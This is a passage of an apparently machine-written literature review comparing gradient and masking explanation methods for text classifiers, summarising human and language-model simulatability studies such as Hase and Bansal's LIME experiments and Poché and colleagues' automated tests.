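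Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a larger effect when a language model made the predictions instead of people. They asked GPT-5-mini to predict how three smaller models would answer a second question about a passage, and used a masking method to find what had influenced each model's answer to the first. Telling GPT-5-mini the top-scoring sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, while telling it the top-scoring word changed the share by about one point or less. This supports scoring sentences, but the task was question answering, where a sentence is a natural unit of evidence. In sentiment classification, a single word such as "dreadful" can reveal far more about the model.

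### Predicting the model on new texts

People who understand a classifier should be able to predict its output on texts that haven't been explained to them. Hase and Bansal object that studies including Nguyen's tested people on the same texts they explained, and had no comparison with unexplained examples. In one of Hase and Bansal's own tests, students studied 16 examples with the classifier's answers and predicted its output on new texts, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the other, students predicted how editing a text would affect the classifier's output, with and without an explanation of the original. Both tests balanced the classifier's right and wrong predictions so that students could not succeed by giving the true label.

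Across both tests, LIME raised people's accuracy at predicting the model on film reviews by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of almost 10 points either way. On tables of personal data, such as age and occupation, it raised their accuracy by 11 points. The study is too small to rule out a useful effect on text, and it didn't test gradients.

In one example, the classifier labeled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. Replacing three words, including "bittersweet" with "teary", made the prediction negative. LIME had given every listed word a weight below 0.04 and assigned 0.91 to the constant term, so students had little reason to expect the change.

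Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, found much the same with BERT. Crowd workers edited hotel reviews to lower the confidence of a classifier that detects fake ones. They did no better with popular explanations of individual predictions than with no explanation, but they did do better after seeing the overall word weights of a linear model trained to imitate BERT. A list of words that matter across many reviews may be easier to apply to a new review than separate highlights for each review.

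### Language models in place of participants

Human studies are expensive, so some researchers now use language models in place of people. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 20 texts with a classifier's predictions and word scores, then asked it to predict the classifier's output on 20 new texts. They compared gradient methods, including integrated gradients, with masking methods such as leave-one-out, LIME and KernelSHAP. LIME ranked first, but none of the 45 differences between pairs of methods was significant.

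We can learn little about the methods from this tie, because the language models often ignored the classifier. On IMDB, their answers matched the true labels more than 90% of the time, even without examples or explanations, but matched the classifier's predictions only about half the time. Half of those predictions were wrong by design, so the language models were evidently classifying the reviews themselves. Poché and colleagues recommend using harder tasks and including more of the classifier's mistakes.

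### Why neither family has a clear lead

The studies that found large gaps did not test gradient and masking methods fairly. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni did not test plain or integrated gradients at the embeddings, and Lu and colleagues may have run LIME with too few samples. Nguyen's comparison was fairer and found little difference. However, its small network probably treated words fairly independently, which tends to make methods agree, so the result may not hold for BERT or large language models.

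The choice of method within a family also matters to readers. In the 2024 study, integrated gradients scored 30 points higher than gradient times input on film reviews, a difference as large as many of those between families.

Most of the participants were also paid recruits who saw a classifier briefly and knew nothing about its training data. A content moderator who works with one classifier for months could learn that "seminary" or an actor's name affects its predictions, and might then use the same highlights much better.
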